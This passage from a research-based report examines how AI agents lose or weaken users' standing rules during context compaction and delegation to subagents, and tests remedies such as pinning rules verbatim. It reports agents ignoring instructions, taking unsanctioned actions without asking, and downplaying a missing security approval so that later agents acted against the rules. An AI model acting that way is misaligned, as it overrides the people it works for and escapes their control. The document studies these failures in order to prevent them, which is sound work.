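Retention can take almost any value, even with the same model and prompt. The table gives retention for two summarisers, each with two prompts. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's is a general request for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings". GPT-5.4-mini summarised longer conversations, of about 220,000 tokens.

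| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Research | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

One might suspect that the artificial conversations are to blame for the low figures. But the researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, in the original coding runs, and no method retained more than 28.6%. (GPT-5.4-mini wasn't part of that test.)

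For a delegator, the conditions under which rules are kept matter more than either average. With the Pi prompt on tool-use conversations, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the start of the conversation, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. In short conversations of 10,000 tokens, the better summarisers kept around 90%. Introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised gpt-oss-120b's retention from 24% to 38% with the Pi prompt, and from 9% to 22% with Anthropic's. Repeating the rule also helped, but the benefit had levelled off by about thirty repetitions.

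### Why rules go missing first

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, such as what belongs on the page it is building. It may omit a rule against changing a particular file, because it can keep working without that rule and needs it "only to continue correctly".

If a summary omits a half-finished feature, the agent will still come across the code when it reopens the project, but if the summary omits that the user wanted a pause between phases, the agent won't find that recorded anywhere in the project.

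The explanation fits most of the evidence. Wang and colleagues generally saw process rules, such as always searching the web before answering, disappear most often. Preferences tended to survive best, which is harder to explain because an agent can continue without knowing its user's preferences. But that advantage comes largely from the research conversations, and two of the three preferences in the test were about which sources to choose, which an agent needs to know in the middle of a literature search.

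This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has taken one rule and varied only whether the agent needs it to continue. The losses in AppSci-Bench also don't fit it well, because the coder needed the field name to do its job. Perhaps the delegator left the name out because it wasn't writing the code and so didn't need the name itself.

Asking the summariser to remember rules helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem, as we would expect if the explanation is right. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every constraint meant to govern later responses. On ordinary chats, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, another open-weight model.

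### Collecting the rules separately

A more effective remedy was to record lasting rules separately instead of relying on the summariser to keep them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and decide whether it contained such a rule. An instruction counted as lasting if it would still apply when the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. The model added each rule to a list as one sentence, with a short excerpt from the user's message as evidence. It also saw the assistant's previous message, so that it could interpret instructions like "do that from now on". After compaction, the software attached the list to the summary.

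The extracted list retained between 90.3% and 95.1% of the rules, depending on the kind of conversation, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. The extractor reads only the user's messages, one at a time, so it never has to weigh a rule against the progress of the task.

A delegator could attach the same list to every brief. Nobody has tested that, and the experiment made the extractor's task fairly easy because the researchers wrote the rules themselves, as clear standing instructions. They also don't report how often the extractor listed something that wasn't a rule, or kept a rule that the user had since withdrawn. The extractor leaves out doubtful instructions, so it would catch "Do not contact customers until Friday", but probably not the user's later approval of one invoice reply, which applied to a single email.

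### How a brief differs from a summary

Summaries and briefs are both short texts that a model writes while focused on the work that comes next. Their readers can't see the original, so they can't tell what is missing. Losses can also build up over repeated summaries or layers of delegation. These similarities are good reasons to expect briefs to lose the same kinds of rule that summaries do.

The differences don't all point in one direction:

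| | Summary | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The whole task so far | One piece of the task |
| When the model writes it | When the context is nearly full | Whenever it hands over work |
| Who reads it | The same agent, carrying on | A new instance, often with a narrower role |
| The original conversation | Usually gone from the agent's context | Still in the delegator's context |

A brief should lose fewer of the user's rules than a summary, because a delegator can write it early, when the rules are only a few thousand tokens back, and rules survived best in short conversations. The delegator can also still add a rule it left out.

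A brief probably omits rules that matter more often than a summary does. A summary is supposed to keep everything that still matters, but a delegator writing a brief has to decide which rules apply to this piece of work. It will often be right to leave some out, but it can misjudge which ones, because it has to predict what somebody else will run into, including steps that look harmless, like the satisfaction survey.

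Delegators also add things, as when GPT-5 turned a novel into a song, whereas the compaction studies mainly count what disappears. And a long session can involve both processes. If a process instruction has a 64% chance of surviving one compaction, and the delegator then passes on 90% of the rules it still has, the subordinate receives the instruction about 58% of the time. (The 90% is invented for the example.)

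The few studies that directly examine handoffs between agents agree with the compaction results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *Signed but Not Safe*. One, *Facts Without Rules*, found that handoff summaries keep facts but drop the markers that restrict how the next agent may use them. Another, by Li and Wang, used a financial governance benchmark to measure how far policy facts faded. The figure was 0% with a single agent and 85% with an orchestrator and subagents running on a 32-billion-parameter model.

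*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule can also fail while the text still mentions it. In the paper's example, a reviewer finds that nobody has given security approval for sending a document outside the company. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it "a formality" that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. Searching the handoff for the word "approval" would not reveal the problem, because the word is still there.

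The researchers compared several ways a handoff can weaken a requirement like this. When they passed it on directly, it always stayed binding. When a model compressed the handoff over several simulated steps, the requirement stopped being binding in 97.2% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. When the handoff left the matter for somebody else to deal with, the requirement stopped being binding less often, in 76.7% of cases, but the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. A brief that says "the account team will check whether we can contact customers" may therefore be more dangerous than one that doesn't mention the rule. Putting the full requirement back into weakened handoffs ended the forbidden actions. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers set up the conditions to produce these distortions, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary delegators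 weaken requirements in these ways.

There is good evidence that summaries lose process rules and prohibitions more often than product requirements. The same is probably true of briefs, but Wang and colleagues tested only compaction, and Salle and colleagues left the study of subordinates to future work. Nobody has yet counted these losses in real delegated work.

### What users notice

People who delegate to agents rarely see the brief or the summary. They see what the agent did. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. In 4,367 of them, a classifier found at least one case of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't wanted. The researchers sorted the resulting 6,623 failures into 23 categories, several of which are what a lost rule would look like from outside:

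| Category | What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Ignored an explicit instruction about how to work | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departed from the expected or agreed procedure | 11.5% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Unsanctioned delegation | Started needless subordinates or gave them too much power | 0.6% |

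These are shares of complaints, not failure rates, and most of the posts came from communities that discuss coding or running models at home. In Mittal and colleagues' survey of 73 experienced users, how often people had met each failure was unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit. The share for unsanctioned delegation may be small only because users seldom see what subordinates do.

The categories describe behaviour, so they can't separate a rule the agent lost from one it had and ignored. In one of the survey's scenarios, which a model wrote from real posts, a user tells an agent to work only in a certain folder. It strays, the user reminds it, and a few minutes later it strays again. The agent might have lost the instruction or disregarded it. In another scenario, the agent repeats the user's rules back correctly and then rewrites the whole project, so it clearly had the rules, at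 least when it started.

The users rated failures as more serious when they expected the failures to be hard to notice. They rated under-escalation and unsanctioned delegation as both serious and hard to notice. This makes lost rules hard to catch by watching the results. The user with the support backlog would hear about an email sent on Tuesday only if a customer replied or somebody checked the outbox.

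When asked about longer-term changes, the users most often said they would change their instructions (36% of suggestions). When the agent had overstepped its authority, they were more likely to suggest changing its permissions, which subordinates usually inherit regardless of what the brief says.

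## Keeping the rule's wording intact

Rules mostly disappear when a model rewrites the text around them or decides that the next agent won't need them. A delegator can take both decisions out of the model's hands. It can:

- copy each rule into the brief word for word;
- keep the rules in a separate list and attach that list to every brief;
- put the rules in a channel that no model summarises, such as the system prompt;
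- point the subordinate to the file or message that contains the rule.

In a system such as *SearchSwarm* (2026), a subordinate gets no context beyond the brief, so a list or a pointer still has to go into the brief.

### Copying instead of paraphrasing

A paraphrase can change what a rule covers and still sound right. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file but not another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function "from everywhere". The agent followed it, and the tests failed. Such changes are less common than omissions, which caused roughly 90% of the failures the paper traced to summaries, but they are easy to make. If the assistant rewrites "Do not contact customers until Friday" as "Hold off on outreach this week", the ban no longer clearly covers replies, and it now lasts through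 the weekend.

Ordinary code can check whether a rule was copied verbatim. In the delegation system that Chen and colleagues tested for *Signed but Not Safe*, the delegator quotes each of the user's requirements exactly and adds a condition that code can evaluate. The software discards any quotation it can't find in the user's request, including those the delegator invented or reworded.

The experiment used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and 48 synthetic business requests that only the delegator could read. When the delegator passed the requirements on in free text, the final decision broke at least one of them in 62.5% of runs. With the quotations, and code that checked the final decision against them, this fell to 14.6%. But the system achieved this mostly by declining to decide, so the share of fully correct decisions rose only from 37.5% to 47.9%.

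The delegator's list was the weak point, since it missed or misstated the most important requirement in 19% of runs. When the researchers supplied a correct list, violations fell to zero. Two larger models didn't benefit. With gpt-oss-20b, for example, a version of the quotation list led to violations in 11.1% of runs, compared with 2.8% for a structured message without checks.

Code can check that a quotation matches its source, but this check misses any rule the delegator forgot to quote. It would also pass a rule the user has since withdrawn, because the old wording is still in the source.

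### What happens when a summary drops the rule

Shiyang Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how much an agent's compliance with a rule depends on whether the rule is still in the text. The experiments concern compaction within a single agent, not delegation. In each test run, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, worked on other things for a while, and then got a request it could hardly fulfil without breaking the rule. Code checked the resulting action, for instance the address on the email.

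Chen used nine rules and seven models, and ran 1,323 episodes across seven conditions, or 189 per condition. Four of the conditions matter here:

| What the agent had in its context | Episodes that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, with the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the conversation | 30% |
| A summary, with the rule's exact text inserted again | 0% |
| A conversation that never contained the rule | 47% |

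The 30% violation rate is worse than it looks, because agents that had never seen the rule broke it only 47% of the time. Compliance was 70% with the summaries and 53% without the rule, so by the formula for effective retention, the summaries preserved (70 − 53) ÷ (100 − 53), or about 36%, of the effect the rule could have had.

Models differed widely in how often they broke the rule after compaction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke it in 59% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none, though each figure comes from only 27 episodes. Chen also set a tight word limit for the summaries. In a separate test, lowering the limit from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%.

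Summarizing a conversation changes much more than one rule, so Chen isolated the rule's effect with GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60% of the time when given a summary without it. The violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

GLM-5.1's clean record in the main experiment therefore came from the summaries it wrote, not from unusual caution. Chen confirmed this by having three models act on one another's summaries. The table gives the share of episodes in which the acting model broke the rule, with 15 episodes per cell:

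| Who wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Changing which model wrote the summaries moved the average violation rate by up to 51 percentage points, from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Changing the acting model moved it by up to 26 points, about half as much. If briefs work the same way, a careful subordinate can't make up for a delegator that leaves rules out.

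Summaries increased violations of some of the nine rules far more than others. Five were local policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write only in English, and violations of these rose from 0% to 50%. The other four were general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of those rose by only 6 percentage points. Models have learned in training to refuse requests that break such norms, so they often refuse even when nobody has stated the rule. They haven't learned in training that this company wants silence until Friday, so they can know that only if the rule's text reaches them.

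However, the 0% for a visible rule comes from short conversations. In the long conversations that Wang and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b followed early rules poorly, so a delegator that forks its whole history should still repeat the rules in the brief.

### Choosing the channel

The same sentence can reach an agent in several ways, and frameworks treat them differently during compaction. Chen delivered identical local policies through four channels and then compacted the history, using three models:

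| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Standing instruction from the user | 50 points |

The rule in the system message survived because the software did not summarise that message. Claude Code makes a similar distinction. According to *context window*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, but most of the content loaded at the start of a session reloads automatically.

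A subordinate with a long task will go through compactions of its own. If the brief arrived as an ordinary message, it will by then be just the oldest part of the conversation, and the summary may drop a rule even though the delegator copied it exactly. Where the framework allows it, the delegator should put rules in the subordinate's system prompt and leave the rest of the task in the brief.

Developers can't rely on a framework's standard memory tools to keep a rule's wording intact. When Chen used the official summarising component of LangMem, a memory library, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of episodes and GLM in 70%. With an AutoGen component that keeps only the most recent messages, DeepSeek broke it every time. Methods that always keep the oldest message preserved the rule, but only because Chen had stated it at the start. They wouldn't preserve a rule that the user states halfway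 through.

An agent can also preserve a rule's wording by passing along the file that contains it. *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, recommends passing file paths between agents instead of retelling reports, because retelling loses qualifiers, source links and open questions first. The slides offer no measurements, but *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for returning to the source. Better reasoning can help an agent use a report, but if the report lacks the information needed to settle a decision, the agent can get it only from the source.

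They also show that two equally short reports can leave the recipient with different amounts of work. Suppose a planner has room for eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the remaining one. For each appointment, a specialist can report either whether one particular provider is free or whether any provider is. A yes to the second question tells the planner which record to open to find the provider. A pointer to a rule can work similarly. "Read rules.md" gives the subordinate no reason to hurry. If the instruction is instead "The user has restricted contact with customers; read rules.md before you send anything or close a ticket", the subordinate knows that a restriction exists and when to look it up. For a rule as short as the Friday one, copying the text is simpler.

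### Pinning, step by step

Pinning means keeping a rule's exact text outside the material to be summarised and inserting it again afterwards. Chen tested it for compaction. The steps below extend it to briefs:

1. **Record the rule.** When the user states a lasting rule, the software saves the exact words in a list outside the conversation, with the time and a link to the message. A small model can spot the rules, like the extractor that Wang and colleagues used.
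2. **Check the quotation.** Code confirms that the words appear in the user's message.
3. **Insert the list after every compaction.** The software adds it to the new summary unchanged, then checks that every rule is there.
4. **Attach the list to every brief.** The delegator writes the rest of the brief and can comment on the rules, but can't edit them.
5. **Use the original at every level.** When a subordinate delegates, the software attaches the same list, not the subordinate's version of it.
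6. **Update by replacing.** When the user changes a rule, the new wording takes the old one's place, and the software sends it to subordinates that are already working.
7. **Retire the rule.** When the user withdraws a rule or it expires, the software removes it from the list and tells the same subordinates.

The Friday rule would need an update if the user said on Wednesday, "You can answer people who write in, but nothing else until Friday." An agent that received both versions would have to work out which one applied. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that when facts changed over time, memory systems that only added entries did worse than having no memory at all, while systems that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. An outdated rule could mislead an agent in the same way as an outdated fact.

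Software can easily flag the Friday rule on Friday, but the user may have meant either the start of the day or the end. The assistant should ask which before letting the rule lapse, because keeping a rule a few hours too long usually does less harm than sending an email too soon.

Recording who said what also helps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the system kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. Labelling each entry with its authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions. In a list of rules, such labels could distinguish the user's words from the assistant's interpretation of them. For example, if the assistant inferred "Replies to invoice questions are fine" from one approval, the label would mark it as an interpretation, even if the inference was good.

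Pinning a rule took only about 47 tokens in Chen's tests, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It also didn't make agents too cautious. When Chen asked for permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of them, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the conversation. The relevant rule still worked when Chen pinned it among 15 others. Sixteen rules of that length take about 750 tokens, so a delegator can usually send the whole list instead of guessing which rules a subordinate will need.

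Santos-Grueiro arrived at a similar design independently. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) argues that rules shouldn't compete with ordinary text for limited space. It also says that protecting the rules this way complements rather than replaces software that blocks forbidden actions.

Labelling a rule as an instruction is a poor substitute for keeping its wording intact. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) changed only the label on restrictions, from "context" to "instructions". On their scale from 0 (every restriction lost) to 1 (every restriction intact), survival changed by at most 0.07, sometimes for the worse.

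### How losses add up over several levels

Pinning is most valuable when subordinates have subordinates of their own. If each handoff keeps a rule with probability p, independently of the others, the rule survives k handoffs with probability p to the power k, or pᵏ. The retention that Salle and colleagues measured in real coding sessions, 81% for all constraints and 64% for process instructions, gives:

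| Kept at each handoff | After one | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

If handoffs lost process instructions as often as those summaries did, about one in nine instructions would reach the fifth level. Pinning keeps the losses from multiplying because each level receives the original list. If the software catches 90% of rules when the user states them, 90% can reach the fifth level.

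The formula is a rough guide, because handoffs are unlikely to be independent. Some rules are easier to keep than others, and a rule that has survived one handoff is probably one of the easy ones. Suppose half of all rules always survive and the other half survive each handoff with probability 0.62. The average survival rate for the first handoff is still 0.81, but after five handoffs 55% of the rules remain, compared with the 35% given by the formula. Using the same model at every level has a similar effect, since the model will tend to keep and drop the same things each time.

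Rules can also be lost faster as delegation goes deeper. A brief for the third level covers a narrower task than a brief for the first, so more of the user's rules will look irrelevant. A rule that one agent has already softened is easier for the next to leave out.

The evidence is mixed. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 project rules into a conversation with Claude, such as a client's veto of the data store Redis, and had the model summarise it repeatedly. After one round 91% of the rules were intact, after two 62%, and after three 46%. If every round had kept 91% of the remaining rules, 83% would have been intact after two rounds and 75% after three. Total compression also rose from 9-fold to 31-fold, so later summaries had less room for rules.

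Salle and colleagues saw the opposite in their long coding runs, where more rules survived than pᵏ predicts. The first summary kept about 69% of the three rules. At that rate, only about 3% would have been left by the tenth summary, but about 36% were. Their figures combine models that lose nearly every rule with models that lose few, and pᵏ underestimates how many rules survive in such a mixture.

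### Experiments on repeated retelling

Several researchers have had models pass a text along a chain, as in the game of telephone. The results depend heavily on what each model is told to do.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through Gemini 3.0 Flash 100 times in a row, each time asking it to share "the important parts" with the next agent. Of 26 details in the article, about 9 survived. Nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the text barely changed. A constant rate of loss that ended at 9 would have left about 21 details at step 20, so this is further evidence against the simple formula. Names and places lasted longest, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared early. The article contained no rules, but a rule's exceptions and conditions may be just as vulnerable, since they also qualify a main statement.

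Far more survived when Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, told models to pass on everything. Six instances of a model relayed task briefs in turn, each containing twelve facts, including deadlines and prohibitions. At least 97% of the facts survived all six steps in every format with a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, compared with between 61% and 82% with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

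The strong model lost nothing when Zeng told it to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes verbatim. Those messages averaged 143 tokens, compared with 194 for JSON, a structured data format that did almost as well. One sentence telling each agent to copy the rules exactly is therefore a good start for a delegator without special software. The two experiments also differed in their texts and models, but the instruction is probably the main reason their results differed. Ordinary delegation is more like the first experiment, because a delegator has to select what its subordinate needs.

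Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the weak model's chains, and three steps later 83% to 100% of the chains still had the wrong name, depending on the format. If the first delegator misquotes a rule, careful subordinates will pass the misquotation all the way down, so the check against the user's own message should come first.

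In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues passed text through chains of translations by language models. They found that distortion grew with the length of the chain and often with the variety of languages and models in it. Restrictive prompts and less random output reduced the distortion.

Agents are especially likely to drop rules when their messages must be short. In *Facts Without Rules*, agents passed on information with restrictions attached, such as "for the scheduler only". With a 25-word limit, they completely dropped between 25% and 39% of the restrictions, depending on the model, but none of the facts the next agent needed for its task. GPT-5-mini's survival score for restrictions was 0.95 in ordinary handoffs, 0.92 with a 40-word limit and 0.69 with a 25-word limit. A delegator that wants short briefs should exempt the rules from the word limit.

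The same researchers followed 12 scenarios through three handoffs. When each agent could read the whole previous message, the later handoffs caused no clear further loss. When agents recalled only part of it, the score fell by another 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-32B between the first handoff and the third.

Newer models still lose information in handoffs. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), chains of GPT-6 Astra agents took over from one another and scored 4.12 out of 5 on average in the later half of the chain. A single agent that kept its memory scored 4.57. The chains were losing what agents had learned about their surroundings, which is harder to write down than a rule, and pinning would do little to preserve it.

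### Exact words can still mislead

Pinning works only for rules that somebody can quote, as Chen acknowledges, so it can't carry the assistant's unwritten understanding about invoice replies.

A rule may be too vague to guide even someone who can quote it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini sensitive information with restrictions of different strengths. With no restriction, the model revealed the information in 44 of 48 cases. It still did so in 35 when the text said "use discretion", in 6 when the text said "Please consider not disclosing", and in 2 when the text directly ordered it not to disclose the particular fact.

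"Do not contact customers until Friday" is as direct as any of these but much less specific about what it forbids. A subordinate could receive the rule word for word, at the top of its system prompt and after every compaction, and still let the satisfaction survey go out on Wednesday because it doesn't think of a survey as contact.

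## How models read an ambiguous rule, and how to narrow the range of readings

A subordinate that has the Friday rule but doesn't know the user later approved an invoice reply has to decide for itself what "contact" covers. A model's default reading is how it interprets an ambiguous rule when it has no guidance on what the rule means.

A model's default reading of a rule can be surprising. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, GPT-4 closed the doors and kept the lift where it was. It kept the doors closed even after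 the researchers said that sixteen hours had passed and one passenger was crying. Hardly anyone who gave a lift that rule would want it to do this, but nothing in the model's context ruled out that reading.

### Measuring disagreement

If a rule is clear, different readers should give the same answer about a particular case. One way to measure ambiguity is therefore to ask several readers whether an action complies with the rule, and calculate the entropy of their answers, which is a standard measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

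H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of readers who gave answer y, and the sum is over all answers. Suppose five readers say whether the subordinate may answer the invoice question before Friday.

- If all five agree, H = −(1 × log₂ 1) = 0 bits.
- If they split 4 to 1, H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits.
- If they split 3 to 2, H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits.

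For yes-or-no answers, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the readers split evenly. Averaging the entropy over many cases gives a score for the rule. The score doesn't measure whether the readers are right, so a rule still scores 0 if five readers all misunderstand the user in the same way.

### Five models and 56 rules

He and colleagues applied this measure to 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. They rephrased each one as a requirement, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open-weight models then judged whether ChatGPT's responses in real conversations with people complied with each rule. The models were Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B. They judged all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, and the five most disputed rules on 5,000.

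For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". The models disagreed on it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81, which implies that they split 3 to 2 in roughly half of all conversations. Even on one of the least disputed rules, about respecting freedom of thought and religion, they disagreed 21% of the time.

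Models probably disagree so much about the equality rule because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If somebody asks for a recipe and gets one, one model may mark the response as breaking the rule because it doesn't mention equality, while another may treat the rule as not applicable. Four of the five most disputed rules raise this problem, because they require the response to show something, such as caution or a preference for human control. A prohibition like the Friday rule mostly avoids it, because an agent can comply by doing nothing. Disagreement over the 20 rules may therefore overstate how often models would disagree about typical user prohibitions, though the word "contact" is still vague.

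### Which way models lean

To find the models' default readings, He and colleagues asked each model to judge the same cases three times. The first time, they gave no guidance. The second time, they told it to read the rule narrowly, by the ordinary sense of the words, without guessing at any wider aim. The third time, they told it to read the rule broadly, in whatever way best served the rule's purpose, even if that meant departing from the text. Where the narrow and broad instructions led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict matched the one given without guidance.

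All five models leaned towards broad readings on average. But most of them gave narrow readings to a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, and to one about not offending non-western cultural traditions. Broad readings dominated entirely for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity.

"Broad" in this sense doesn't mean that the rule forbids more. The two instructions might settle the five cases from the support backlog like this:

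| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the invoice question | Forbidden, since a reply is contact | Depends on the purpose |
| Posting a notice about the data leak | Probably allowed, since it addresses nobody | Depends on the purpose |
| Letting the satisfaction survey go out | Unclear | Depends on the purpose |
| Phoning the customer during the robbery | Forbidden | Almost certainly allowed |
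| Sending an offer to the former customer | Allowed | Probably forbidden |

A broad reading makes the ban looser for the robbery and stricter for the former customer. In the other three cases, the subordinate has to guess why the user made the rule unless the delegator passes on the reason.

Later experiments in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) make the broad lean look less general. They tested 13 models on cases in which a rule's wording and purpose can conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbances. A blind customer's guide dog breaks the wording but not the purpose, while a misbehaving pet monkey breaks the purpose but not the wording. In the first experiment, with four models, both wording and purpose affected every model's verdicts, as they did people's. Wording had the larger effect in cases that were already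 on the web, but the gap was smaller in new cases the researchers wrote.

Longer reasoning made no detectable difference for most models, though Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss gave more weight to a rule's purpose when they reasoned more. The researchers told the models each rule's purpose, whereas the models in the earlier study had to infer it, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a delegator can't use "models read broadly" alone to predict how its subordinate will read a particular rule.

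### Whether newer models agree more

The five models in the 2025 study were small and are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with current models, but several researchers have tested parts of it.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used much stronger judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The judges read OpenAI's model spec, a long document about how OpenAI's models should behave, and judged whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.42.

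In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 judged the resulting curriculum compliant because nothing in it was false, while Claude judged it non-compliant because it left out well-established science. After checking such disagreements, the researchers concluded that most came from different interpretations of the spec rather than oversights. No judge was consistently stricter than the others, so a delegator couldn't correct for the differences by assuming, say, that Claude always reads rules strictly. The researchers had designed the questions to force a choice between two values, so ordinary work would probably produce less disagreement.

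Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared how six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which of two responses a written principle favoured. When two different models both judged the principle applicable, they agreed 73% of the time. Agreement within a single model was 81%. Many of the principles were vague, because models had written them to explain people's recorded preferences, but the small gap still shows that using the same model for every subordinate removes only part of the disagreement.

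The wording of a question about a rule can also change the answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) points to evidence that models' judgements about legal meaning are highly sensitive to phrasing. According to *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026), leading models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones, but can still answer implausibly when they have to say yes or no. One of its example questions is whether installing a trampoline in a garden counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. A subordinate about to close a ticket has to make the same kind of yes-or-no choice about what counts as "contact".

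### How other rules change the reading

A subordinate usually receives several rules at once, which changes how it reads each one. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six more recent judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 500 conversations. The judges applied 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's model spec, first one at a time and then all together.

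Depending on the model, judges gave significantly different verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules when they saw the whole list instead of one rule alone. They were almost always more lenient with the whole list. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation of any rule when it saw all 57. With the whole list, all six models were also less likely to find a breach of a rule that matters a great deal in delegation, the one against pursuing objectives other than those given.

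The researchers also compared each judge's verdict on the whole list with what its verdicts on the separate rules implied, counting the list as broken if any rule was. The two conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Part of that increase comes from asking more questions. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time, 57 separate questions would produce at least one false alarm in about 44% of conversations. The lenient reading may also sometimes be the better one, since other rules can legitimately limit what a rule means. But the changes in verdicts on individual rules show that the list itself affects how judges read them.

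This complicates pinning the full list of rules to every brief. In Chen's tests, a pinned rule still worked among 15 others, but the requests plainly broke it. Liao and colleagues included many arguable cases, where a long list may do more harm.

Telling the judge to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced the conflicts for three models but increased them for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Revising the list worked better for the one judge the researchers tried it on, Gemma 4 31B. An automated procedure produced two new versions, which made verdicts consistent in 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations where they had previously conflicted, and introduced new conflicts in 4%. Both versions added rules stating which other rules took priority and where exceptions applied. A delegator can do the same in a sentence, for instance by writing that the ban on contacting customers takes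 priority over the instruction to resolve as many tickets as possible.

### Telling the subordinate how to read

He and colleagues tried two remedies for disagreement about a single rule. The first was to prescribe a way of reading it. They wrote twelve instructions based on principles that judges use to interpret statutes. Besides the narrow and broad instructions, these included:

- **Omitted case:** don't stretch the rule to situations that it neither mentions nor reasonably implies.
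- **Negative implication:** if the rule lists certain things, assume that it leaves out everything else on purpose.
- **Surplus meaning:** assume that every word adds something, and avoid any reading that makes part of the rule redundant.

The table gives the average entropy across the five original models for the five most disputed rules. Lower numbers mean more agreement.

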